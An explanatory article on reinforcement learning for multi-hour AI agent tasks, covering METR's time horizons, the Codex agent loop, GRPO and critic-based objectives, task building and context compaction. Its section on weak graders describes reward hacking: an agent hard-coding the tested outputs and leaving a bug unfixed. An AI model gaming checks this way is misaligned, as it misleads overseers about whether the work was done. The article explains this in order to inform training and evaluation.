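# Reinforcement Learning for Long Tasks and the Benchmarks That Measure Multi-Hour Work by AI Agents

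## Agents, long tasks and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for long tasks trains AI models to do work that takes many steps, such as writing a program or finding a bug in one. The model attempts a task in a simulated workplace, a person or an automated grader scores the result, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. AI companies first used reinforcement learning mainly to improve single answers. In the second half of 2025, they began releasing models trained to work on one task for hundreds of steps.

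A second line of work tries to measure how far such models get. Its best-known product is the time horizon, roughly the length of task, timed on skilled people, at which a model succeeds half the time. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, described agents that could not carry out substantive projects by themselves. They often seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than knowing how to do a single step. Twenty months later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities were "getting harder to measure".

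### One software task, step by step

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, stored as numbers. The model produces one token at a time, computing each from the tokens before it. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including those it produces.

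A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software gives it tools, carries out the actions specified in that text and returns the results. This software is called a scaffold (some companies say "harness"). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small request through Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming. The user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers.

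Codex first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools (one runs commands on the computer, another keeps a plan), the rules on which files the agent may change, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. The model responds with some brief reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, adds the model's response and the README's contents to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

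The model now has the contents of the README and can call another tool, perhaps to open the source code or edit the README. The loop repeats in the same way until the model writes to the user instead of calling another tool, for example to say that it has added a diagram of the client and the server. If the user replies that something is missing from the diagram, the reply is added to the end of the same history and the loop starts again.

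Codex sends the full history each time because the model keeps nothing between calls, so the prompt grows with every command and file. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls on one request and exhaust the context window. When that happens, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which is called compaction.

The agent's work is the changed file, not the message it writes at the end. *Agentic RL*, Wolfe's overview of training methods for agents, makes the same distinction more formally. It defines the state of a task at any moment as the text in the agent's context and the condition of the outside world, which the agent's tool calls have altered. The environment consists of the task, the tools and this outside world of files and programs. An episode is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the final result; technical papers often call it a "rollout" or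 "trajectory". A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the episode succeeded, and a careful one inspects the file rather than relying on the message.

Any score measures a model and its scaffold together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, defines an agent as a model combined with a scaffold. Before METR scores a new model, it tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability, according to its page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

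### Human time, run time and tokens

People call a task "long" in at least three senses, and much confusion about AI agents comes from mixing them up. The first is human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete the task, whether measured or estimated. The second is run time, which is how long the agent keeps working. The third is the amount of activity in the episode, counted in steps or tokens. This largely determines what the run costs and whether it fits in the context window.

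Human and agent times for the same task can differ widely, as they did on MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR. Each MirrorCode task asks an agent to rebuild an existing program without access to its source code or the internet. The new version must reproduce the original's output exactly, including on tests hidden from the agent. One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the agent was about 6 to 50 times faster.

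The width of that range is a reason for caution, since it comes from an estimate and not from timing someone doing the job. The best versions of gotree also failed one of 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command for date annotations, so by the strictest standard the task remains unsolved. The model may also have seen gotree in its training data, because the software is open-source. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and concluded that it did not dominate the benchmark's results, but could not rule out some effect. These caveats do not eliminate the gap between weeks and hours.

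Agents are usually faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR says they are "several times faster" on its own tasks but declines to give exact figures, because run time depends on the scaffold and on which company hosts the model. Much of the advantage comes from taking fewer actions, since an agent can often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error, and it has less to look up.

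An agent can equally run for a long time on a task that would take a person a modest or unknown amount of time. In November 2025 OpenAI said that its new model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked on a single task for "more than 24 hours" in internal tests. The Decoder pointed out that the company gave no details of the tasks. In the same month METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes, on TH1, its original task set of March 2025. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI's is the model's run time, while METR's is the time a person would need for tasks on which METR would expect the model to succeed half the time.

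Run time is weak evidence of ability, because an agent can also spend a day repeating the same failed repair. Run time also depends on how much the tester will pay. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that many programming benchmarks cap spending at around $1 to $10 per task, and their runs end within minutes or at most hours. By contrast, a single MirrorCode run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

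Token counts can also mislead. The scaffold sends the history again at every step, so a total can include the same README once or a hundred times, depending on the counting method. The counts still give a sense of scale. Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, describes an experiment at OpenAI in which an agent built a design tool from an empty folder. It ran for about 25 hours, used about 13 million tokens and produced some 30,000 lines of code. Choi doesn't say how long the project would take a person, so the run can't be placed on a scale of human time like METR's.

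### Tasks that are long as a whole

METR does not count every task that takes a person many hours as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would take a person a thousand hours, but METR treats them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The same applies to searching for a few facts in ten million words of text. Many people, or many copies of a model, could share either job without needing to know what the others had found. METR wants its tasks to be coherent units that are harder to divide. Its typical example is a fault in a complex system where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

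A task is long as a whole when its later steps depend on earlier ones. In real projects, the degree of dependence varies. Several programmers could divide gotree's forty-odd commands among themselves to some extent, but the commands have to work together as one program, and everyone has to follow the early choices about its structure.

Dependence between steps also makes such tasks hard for an agent that handles each step well. Suppose every step goes right 99% of the time and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The agent then completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time, a hundred-step task 37% of the time and a three-hundred-step task 5% of the time. If the reliability of each step rises to 99.9%, the last figure becomes 74%. This calculation is too simple, because agents can notice and repair mistakes. In Choi's experiment, the agent ran tests after each milestone and had instructions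 to fix any failure before it went on. Still, an agent can get further on long tasks by making fewer errors per step or by recovering from them better, and training can work on both.

### Learning from scored attempts

The first and largest part of a model's training is pretraining. The model processes large amounts of text, much of it from the web, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) class this as imitation in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works. Developers can then train the model to imitate worked examples of good answers, but these are hard to obtain in quantity, especially for long tasks, because somebody has to spend two weeks demonstrating a two-week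 project.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without demonstrations. The model attempts the same task several times, and a grader gives each attempt a score (the reward). Training then adjusts the weights to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Suppose an agent tries eight times to repair a faulty program and two of the repairs pass the tests. The update favours what the agent did in those two attempts, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. Nobody has to write down how to find the fault, but somebody has to supply the task and a reliable way to recognise a solution. If all eight attempts fail, a simple pass-or-fail reward scores them equally, so there is no basis for making any of them more likely.

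In the older form of this training, an episode consisted of one response, which a grader scored. For agents, Zhang and colleagues describe an episode of many steps, in which each action can change the environment and the agent sees only part of the result. The reward may come entirely at the end of the task or partly along the way, for signs of progress such as a passed test. Training aims to maximize the expected total reward over the whole episode, so it can reinforce an action that brings no immediate reward, such as reading a file carefully, if that action tends to lead to success later. Working out which of several hundred actions deserves the credit is difficult, and it is the main task of the training algorithms.

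ToRL, a method for teaching models to use a code interpreter, shows the idea on a small scale. As Wolfe recounts, its developers gave a model about 29,000 competition mathematics problems and let it write and run code while solving them. A correct final answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. Nobody told the model when code would help, but over the first hundred rounds of training the share of problems on which it wrote code rose from 40% to 80%, and a larger share of that code ran without errors. A model with seven billion parameters ended up 14.7 percentage points more accurate than a version trained on demonstrations. An extra penalty for code that failed to run did not help, and the developers suspected that it made the model too cautious. Because each run of code held up training, most of the experiments allowed only one per problem, far fewer than the hundreds of commands an agent may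 issue on a long task.

ToRL left out questions that were hard to verify, such as proofs, and kept those where a program could compare the model's answer with a known one. This choice is typical and explains why mathematics and programming came first. Training needs more scores than human graders could supply. According to Wolfe, a single update may require thousands of simultaneous episodes, each in its own isolated copy of the environment. A program's test suite can score that many attempts and applies the same standard to each.

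The README request would be a poor training task by comparison. A program can check that the file contains a diagram, but whether the diagram would help a newcomer understand the project is a matter of judgement. A model trained only on the program's check might learn to insert any diagram at all. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing what the task's designers intended. For some other work, the results also arrive late. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. It cites the choice of a new research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is harder to apply because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

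The tests, like the training, favour tasks that are convenient to score automatically. METR designs the tasks behind its time horizons to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success that a program can evaluate, and most of them come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Much of the measurement therefore covers the kind of work where one would expect reinforcement learning to have helped most. In November 2026, METR added tasks that depend more on judgement, and the results were weaker. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

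### The models of late 2025

OpenAI introduced GPT-5-Codex, its first version of GPT-5 for programming agents, in September 2025, and GPT-5.2 in December. Choi, who writes for the company, says the December release was when people began to believe that autonomous coding agents could be reliable, and reports a "huge jump" in how long the model could follow instructions. For his own 25-hour run with the later GPT-5.3-Codex, he gave the agent a written specification, a plan divided into milestones, a running record of decisions and a set of tests, and he credits the success to that combination. A better scaffold, a larger budget or better pretraining could each lengthen the tasks that an agent completes, with or without new reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell from Choi's account what the training of late 2025 changed.

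Companies report how long their agents' day-long sessions ran, but run time indicates little about difficulty. The time a task takes a person is a better measure. Using it requires tasks that take people as long as the models can now manage, people willing to do them, and graders able to judge the results. By May 2026 METR was running short of such tasks, and it then added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with TH1.1, the enlarged task set it had introduced that January.

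## How reinforcement learning trains a model on long tasks

The most detailed public accounts of this training come from developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One of the most complete is *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a paper that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2025 alongside a model of the same name. The paper covers the training objective, the supply of tasks and the corrections that kept training stable.

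### One training cycle

A training cycle begins with a task, such as fixing a reported bug in an open-source program, and tests that fail until the bug is fixed. The training system creates, say, 16 isolated copies of the program, and the current model attempts the fix in each. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps or time.

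The grader then runs the tests and gives each episode a reward, here 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Training software converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse the episode went than expected. It then adjusts the weights so that tokens from episodes with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens from episodes with a negative advantage become less likely. A single update usually draws on many tasks. The updated model then attempts new tasks, and DeepSeek repeated this process for thousands of steps.

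An episode's history also contains text that the model did not write, such as file contents and error messages. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes an open-weight model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, excludes this text from the update. The text still influences what the model writes next, but the model does not learn to produce it.

### The group-relative objective

DeepSeek trains with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here means the model. GRPO judges each attempt against other attempts at the same task. If the model produces a group of $G$ episodes and the grader gives them the rewards $R_1$ to $R_G$, the advantage of episode $i$ is its reward minus the group's average:

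$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

If two of eight attempts at a repair pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Some versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GLM-5's developers did this when they trained the model on mathematics and other reasoning, but not when they trained it on agent tasks.

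Training then calculates a quantity $S_i$ for each episode and looks for weights that make its average, $J(\theta)$, as large as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\cdots+S_G}{G}\right]$$

$$S_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over tasks and the episodes the model produces on them. The model wrote $n_i$ tokens in episode $i$, indexed by $t$, and $S_i$ is an average over those tokens. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives to token $t$, divided by the probability given by the older copy of the model that produced the episode. If an update raises a token's probability from 10% to 12%, the ratio is 1.2. Multiplying the ratio by $A_i$ favours raising the token's probability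 when the episode went well and lowering it when the episode went badly.

The "clip" function confines the ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. With that value, once a token from a successful episode is 1.2 times as likely as before, making it more likely does not increase the objective. The formula takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so the limit applies only to changes in the intended direction, and training can still reverse a change in the wrong direction. The limit is meant to keep one lucky success from changing the model too much, since a handful of episodes is noisy evidence.

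The last term also discourages large changes to the model. $D_{i,t}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities at that token have moved from those of a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. DeepSeek found that in some fields, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none could work better.

Every token in an episode has the same advantage, so a successful repair reinforces the mistaken steps as well as the step that found the fault. This tends to average out because useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, but only over many episodes, and long episodes take a lot of compute.

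### A critic that predicts the outcome

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from which GRPO derives, uses the same clipping but gets its advantages from a second network, the critic. The critic reads the history up to a given point and predicts the eventual reward. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, used one to train coding agents. Their calculation starts with the change in the prediction from one token to the next:

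$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the text in the model's context at token $t$, $V$ is the critic's prediction, and $R_t$ is any reward given at that token, usually zero until the end. The factor $\gamma$, at most 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose the critic predicts a 30% chance of success before the agent runs a test and 60% after the output shows the faulty line. The change of +0.3 is the credit for running the test. If the agent then deletes a file it needs and the prediction drops to 10%, the credit for that step is −0.5, whereas GRPO would give both steps the same credit.

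The advantage of a token adds up this change and all the later ones, with weights that shrink with distance:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

$\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights shrink. With a low value, training relies on the critic's step-by-step predictions, while with a value near 1 it relies mostly on the final result. Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 and tied $\lambda$ to the length of the response. With their setting, a reward at the end of a response keeps about half its weight at the first token, however long the response is.

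A critic is a second large model to train, and its predictions are poor at first. Li and colleagues started theirs from a copy of the agent's weights, trained it for 50 steps before the agent's training began, and then updated it twice for every update of the agent. With the critic, they needed only one episode per task, because its prediction replaces the comparison with other attempts at the same task.

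### Why long tasks yield so little to learn from

Uncorrected errors compound quickly as tasks get longer. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 37% of 100-step tasks but only 0.7% of 500-step tasks. At 99.9% per step, it would complete 61% of the 500-step tasks. An agent that almost never succeeds provides very little signal for training.

If the agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a task, the chance that all 16 episodes in a group fail is 0.99^16, or about 85%. Every advantage in such a group is 0, so the model learns nothing from it. Groups of 64 would lower that chance to 53% but require four times as many episodes per task. The model also learns nothing from a task that the agent always solves, so training needs tasks on which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

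Even a group with one success gives little information about individual steps. An agent that is right on 99% of steps makes about five mistakes in 500 steps, and if the episode fails, GRPO lowers the probability of the roughly 495 correct steps as well. This is the credit assignment problem, and a critic helps with it only to the extent that its predictions are accurate.

Long episodes also take up most of the training time. In a *PEARL* (2026) experiment that trained an eight-billion-parameter model to repair software, running the episodes took 81.8% of the total time, even though that stage had four times as many processors as the model updates.

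### Starting short and giving partial credit

One remedy is to keep episodes short at first and lengthen them as the model improves. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small models in simulated environments for web browsing, search, games and science experiments. On the search tasks, a limit of 10 turns brought faster early progress than a limit of five, but performance soon collapsed. With five turns, training stayed stable and then levelled off. Raising the limit in stages gave the best result. The researchers argue that a model given many turns early in training spends them on repetitive reasoning and useless actions, and that long episodes make it harder to tell which actions mattered.

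*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to much longer work, training an agent to reproduce machine-learning research papers. The agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments, which can take around 12 hours. Running every training episode to the end was impractical, so the researchers cut episodes off after two hours, then four, then six. On PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 such papers, the agent's score rose from 55.92 before reinforcement learning to 57.29, 58.65 and 62.59 after the two-, four- and six-hour stages. If each stage continued from the one before, as the method describes, part of the rise may come from more training rather than longer episodes.

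This schedule depends on partial credit. Under a pass-or-fail rule, an agent stopped after two hours of a 12-hour job would almost always score zero. KLong uses another language model to grade attempts against a rubric, a branching list of what a good reproduction should contain, so an unfinished attempt can still earn points. But somebody has to decide in advance what counts as progress, and an agent can then learn to collect the easy points. Li and colleagues trained agents to summarise their own history and avoided this problem by giving the summaries no separate score, since a hand-made measure might miss the details that turn out to matter.

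Another way to deal with the shortage of successes is to start with imitation. Before any reinforcement learning, Liu, Ma and colleagues trained their model, KLong, on thousands of episodes by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, filtered for quality. They cut the episodes into overlapping pieces to fit the model's context window and placed the task's research paper at the start of each piece. Imitation raised the PaperBench score from 38.63 to 55.92, a much larger gain than the later reinforcement learning produced. The average episode grew from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. However, imitation requires a stronger model to copy, and KLong still scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 69.75.

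### Training without waiting for the slowest episode

The simplest training setup waits for every episode in a batch to finish before it updates the model. Episodes on long tasks vary so much in length that many processors sit idle while the last few run. GRPO adds to the delay because it cannot compute a group's advantages until the slowest episode in the group has finished.

Asynchronous training separates running episodes from updating the weights. In GLM-5's system, one set of processors runs episodes continuously, and another updates the weights whenever enough finished episodes have arrived. The first set receives the new weights after a fixed number of updates. An episode may therefore come from an older version of the model than the one it helps to train, or from several versions in turn. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a system in which the weights can change between two steps of a running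 episode, so the agent may begin a repair with one set of weights and finish it with another. The developers still capped episodes at 300 turns and one hour.

Saving this time means training on some outdated episodes, which show mistakes the current model might no longer make. The ratio in the objective corrects for moderate differences between the old and current models by comparing a token's current probability with its probability when the agent wrote it. GLM-5's system records the earlier probabilities during the episode and ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a set range. It also records which versions of the model took part in each episode, and discards the episode if the oldest version is too far behind the current one. Long episodes span more updates, so this filter probably discards them more often than short ones.

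DeepSeek drops a stale episode only if its advantage is negative. Its researchers reason that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that the mistakes of a very different model can mislead it. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes running one episode per task, the approach that Li and colleagues combined with their critic. No episode has to wait for the rest of a group, so less of the training data goes stale. Running one episode per task also suits settings that allow only one attempt, such as an environment that keeps changing.

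Small numerical differences can do similar damage. Training usually uses one program to run the model quickly and another to update it, and the two may compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. GLM-5's attention mechanism selects the 2,048 most relevant entries from the preceding text. When its developers used fast versions of this operation that did not always return the same selection for the same input, performance dropped drastically after a few training steps. They switched to a slightly slower version that always returned the same selection.

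### Building tasks and graders in bulk

This training requires many tasks that a program can grade. DeepSeek used about 85,000 to train its agents: 50,275 for web search, 24,667 for repairing software, 5,908 for solving problems with code and 4,417 for general tool use.

The software tasks come from bug reports on GitHub and the fixes programmers submitted for them. DeepSeek collected millions of these matched pairs, filtered them, and had an agent install each program and run its tests. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. GLM-5's developers built more than 10,000 environments in a similar way, covering nine programming languages. They also had AI agents write thousands of command-line tasks, some based on web pages about programming.

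For general tool use, DeepSeek had an agent create the environments too. The agent gathers data on a topic and writes tools for consulting that data. It then proposes a simple task, with a solution and a program that checks answers. It makes the task harder in rounds, revising the solution or the checker until the solution passes. One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, on a budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. A short program can check a plan that takes a long search to find.

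DeepSeek kept only the invented tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This filter removes tasks that are impossible by mistake, but also some hard ones, because an agent with a 1% success rate on a task has a 37% chance of failing it 100 times in a row. The remaining tasks were still difficult. On a sample of 50, the version of DeepSeek's model that had helped create them solved 12% at the first attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62%.

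The scale has since grown. According to codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, agent training for the open-weight model Kimi K3 used 51 million sandboxes, small virtual machines that isolate an agent's work. Smaller groups can share environments through a public hub run by the developers of INTELLECT-3, another open model. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* presents the hub as a way to standardise agent training. However, counts of tasks or sandboxes do not show how long the work would take a person, and the 51 million sandboxes could have held mostly short repairs.

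### Weak graders and reward hacking

DeepSeek's checks establish that a grader accepts a correct answer and, for software, rejects the unrepaired program, but a grader can pass these checks and still accept other wrong answers. If the tests for a repair try only three inputs, the agent can pass by fixing the fault or by writing code that returns the expected output for those three inputs and leaves the fault in place. Both episodes earn a reward of 1, so training reinforces both.

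The problem is worse when success is rare. If real repairs succeed in 1% of attempts and the shortcut works in another 5%, five out of six rewarded episodes contain the shortcut, and each update makes it more common. This doesn't require any intention to cheat. A shortcut learned in training can also reappear during testing, which makes the model's scores harder to interpret.

Developers try to close such gaps before training starts. For some of GLM-5's command-line tasks, an agent revised the drafts with instructions to make them robust against exploits and shortcuts. For the tasks based on web pages, the agent that wrote each task was also the first to check it, which is a weaker safeguard because the agent can miss the same flaw both times. When GLM-5's developers trained the model for general conversation, they combined fixed rules with two kinds of AI grader. Graders that output only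 a score are efficient and consistent. Graders that write an evaluation are harder to exploit, but their results vary more from one attempt to the next.

The official code for many papers is available online, so Liu, Ma and colleagues blocked access to it during the task. They also trained against a different AI grader from the one PaperBench uses, partly to save money and partly so that the agent would not learn the official grader's quirks. The substitute gave higher scores. It gave GPT-5 60.66, compared with 52.31 from the official grader, but raised a much weaker model's score only from 13.20 to 14.59. Both graders ranked the three models tested in the same order, but three models are too few to show that the graders would also agree on the small differences between attempts that the agent learns from during training.

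### Scores before and after

Comparing successive released models is a poor way to measure the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers usually change several things at once. GLM-5 scored about 20% higher on average than its predecessor GLM-4.7, but it was also about twice as large, with new pretraining and a different attention mechanism. Testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning is more informative.

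| Source | Starting model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | WebArena (websites) | 9.8 | 26.0 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Deep Search (web search) | 18.8 | 38.3 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | SciWorld (simulated experiments) | 1.5 | 57.0 |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues | KLong after imitation | PaperBench | 55.9 | 62.6 |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues | KLong after imitation | SWE-bench Verified | 60.8 | 62.8 |
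| Li and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air after imitation | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | 59.8 | 66.4 |

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues, which an agent resolves by changing the program so that hidden tests pass. The rows are not comparable because they come from different scaffolds, and the last row uses only a sample of the tasks.

The largest gains in the table come from the shortest and most artificial tasks. In SciWorld, the untrained model often issued invalid commands or tried to use objects that did not respond, so part of the jump from 1.5 to 57.0 comes from learning how the simulator works. Xi and colleagues trained and tested in the same environments, and they describe transfer to new ones as an open problem. Lengthening episodes in stages accounts for only part of the improvement, since the same model trained with a fixed limit reached 22.0 on WebArena and 50.5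 on SciWorld. The WebArena test has about 50 tasks, so the staged method's lead there is two tasks.

KLong's gains shrink outside the kind of work it trained on. Reinforcement learning raised the number of tasks it solved from 304 to 314 out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, from seven to eight out of 48 on a set of hard command-line tasks, and from 15 to 23 out of 300 on a set of security tasks. On 22 machine-learning competitions, the number of entries that beat the median or won a medal rose from five to six. All four results improved, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

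DeepSeek's experiments suggest that the mix of training tasks affects how well a model's skills transfer to other tasks. Its researchers trained an early version of the model with reinforcement learning on the invented tool-use tasks alone, and the model improved substantially on three outside benchmarks of tool use. Training on only code and search did not improve results on those benchmarks. DeepSeek shows this in a graph without exact figures. If the finding holds more widely, training an agent to spend hours repairing software will not automatically make it better at other long tasks.

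Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Arctic-SWE* that reinforcement learning is so hard to set up well that researchers can mistake fixing a badly tuned baseline for the success of a new algorithm. Through careful engineering, their own recipe of known components raised a four-billion-parameter model from 47.4% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B from 56.2% to 65.7%. These gains are larger than those many papers attribute to a new method.

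### What the closed labs disclose

The companies behind the strongest models disclose much less about their training. Bolin's and Choi's accounts of OpenAI's Codex describe the scaffold, the instructions and the length of the runs. They do not give the training objective, the number of environments, the design of the graders or the amount of computing power used for reinforcement learning, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI compares groups of attempts, trains a critic or does something else. The open recipes show that such training can work, but they do not establish that it produced the agents of late 2025 or how much of the strongest models' progress it explains.

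Developers of open models have to infer why their models trail closed ones. In December 2025, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the gap seemed to be widening, and they blamed it partly on too little computing power for training after pretraining. By then they had raised their own reinforcement-learning budget to more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on their next model, places its coding agent level with the open models GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 but still behind closed models.

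## How a model keeps working beyond its context window

A long task can produce far more text than a context window holds. Suppose an agent accumulates two million tokens of commands, file contents, test results and reasoning while it builds a program. GPT-5.3-Codex has a context window of 400,000 tokens, so this history would fill it five times. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have windows of about a million tokens, so each could hold about half of it. The oldest text is often the most important, because it contains the user's request and the reasons for early decisions that later work depends on.

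Most scaffolds respond with compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. If the scaffold compacts GPT-5.3-Codex's history at 360,000 tokens and restarts it at 10,000 each time, the agent goes through five compactions before it reaches two million tokens. Anything it learned at the beginning stays in its context only if all five summaries include it.

### One compaction, step by step

A token count usually triggers compaction. In the system that Li and colleagues used to train coding agents, the scaffold compacts the context when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain free in an 80,000-token window. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that most scaffolds compact only when the window is 90–95% full.

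The scaffold then adds a request for a summary to the end of the history. Li and colleagues ask for the user's instructions, the files the agent examined or changed, the errors it encountered, important decisions and pending work, with exact commands and error messages where they matter. The scaffold builds a new prompt from its general instructions, the model's summary and the last two steps word for word. It also adds a short instruction to rely on those two steps for the current state and to continue without asking questions.

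Everything else leaves the context, including file contents, the output of old commands and the reasoning behind rejected ideas. The agent can reopen the files, which stay on the computer, but it can't recover a rejected idea that appears in neither the files nor the summary. At the next compaction the model sees only the previous summary and what came after it, so, as *MaxIM* (2026) points out, an omitted detail stays lost unless the agent comes across it again.

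Some scaffolds keep the original request word for word through every compaction, but in the setup that Salle and colleagues tested, the summary replaced it along with everything else.

### Training a model on its own summaries

Any capable model can write a summary when a scaffold prompts it to, but the quality varies. Li and colleagues used GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent throughout and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved 49.0% of 200 software tasks with the weakest summariser and 55.5% with the strongest.

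Training can treat the summary as part of what the model writes during an episode. If a summary omits the location of a faulty file, the agent may spend its remaining steps searching for the file and fail. Over many episodes, the final reward makes summaries that include such details more likely, although nobody grades the summaries themselves.

Compaction complicates the reinforcement-learning update because the model no longer works from one growing text. Li and colleagues split each episode at its compactions and give every piece the final reward. Without a correction, an early summary would be credited as if it had led directly to the result, so they reduce its credit according to how many tokens the model wrote afterwards. Removing the correction lowered their larger model's score from 66.4% to 63.0%. The developers of GLM-5.2 adopted this method. In a passage that Wolfe quotes, they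 explain that compaction splits attempts at the same task into different numbers of pieces, so they stopped comparing groups of attempts and trained a critic instead.

Li and colleagues' tests of GLM-4.5-Air separate several effects that a single before-and-after score would hide. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of command-line tasks.

| Reinforcement learning | Compaction during the test | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
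|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| None | Yes | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Without compaction | No | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Without compaction | Yes | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, summaries left out of the update | Yes | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| With compaction, summaries included | Yes | 66.4 | 26.2 |

In the last two rows, the effect of training the summaries is 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, or about four tasks, and 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench. Results for the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash show more clearly that compaction can hurt a model that wasn't trained with it. After reinforcement learning without compaction, the model scored 52.5% on the software tasks, but only 48.2% when the scaffold compacted its history. With compaction and summaries included in training, it reached 56.0%.

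Li and colleagues tested a larger window as an alternative to compaction. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with a 160,000-token window, and it scored 64.0%, slightly below the 66.4% of the version that used compaction. But the version with compaction could fill up to four windows of 80,000 tokens, or twice as many tokens in total.

### A more direct signal for summaries

The final reward is a noisy guide to the quality of a summary, since hundreds of later actions also affect the result. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a second signal, based on the idea that a good summary should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. After each compaction they compare the model's probabilities given the summary with those it would have had given the full history:

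$$D=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid \tilde h,s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h,s_t)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the full history, $\tilde h$ is the compacted version, and $s_t$ is everything since the compaction up to token $t$. $\pi_\theta$ is the model's next-token probabilities, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The sum covers the tokens the agent writes before the next compaction or the end of the task.

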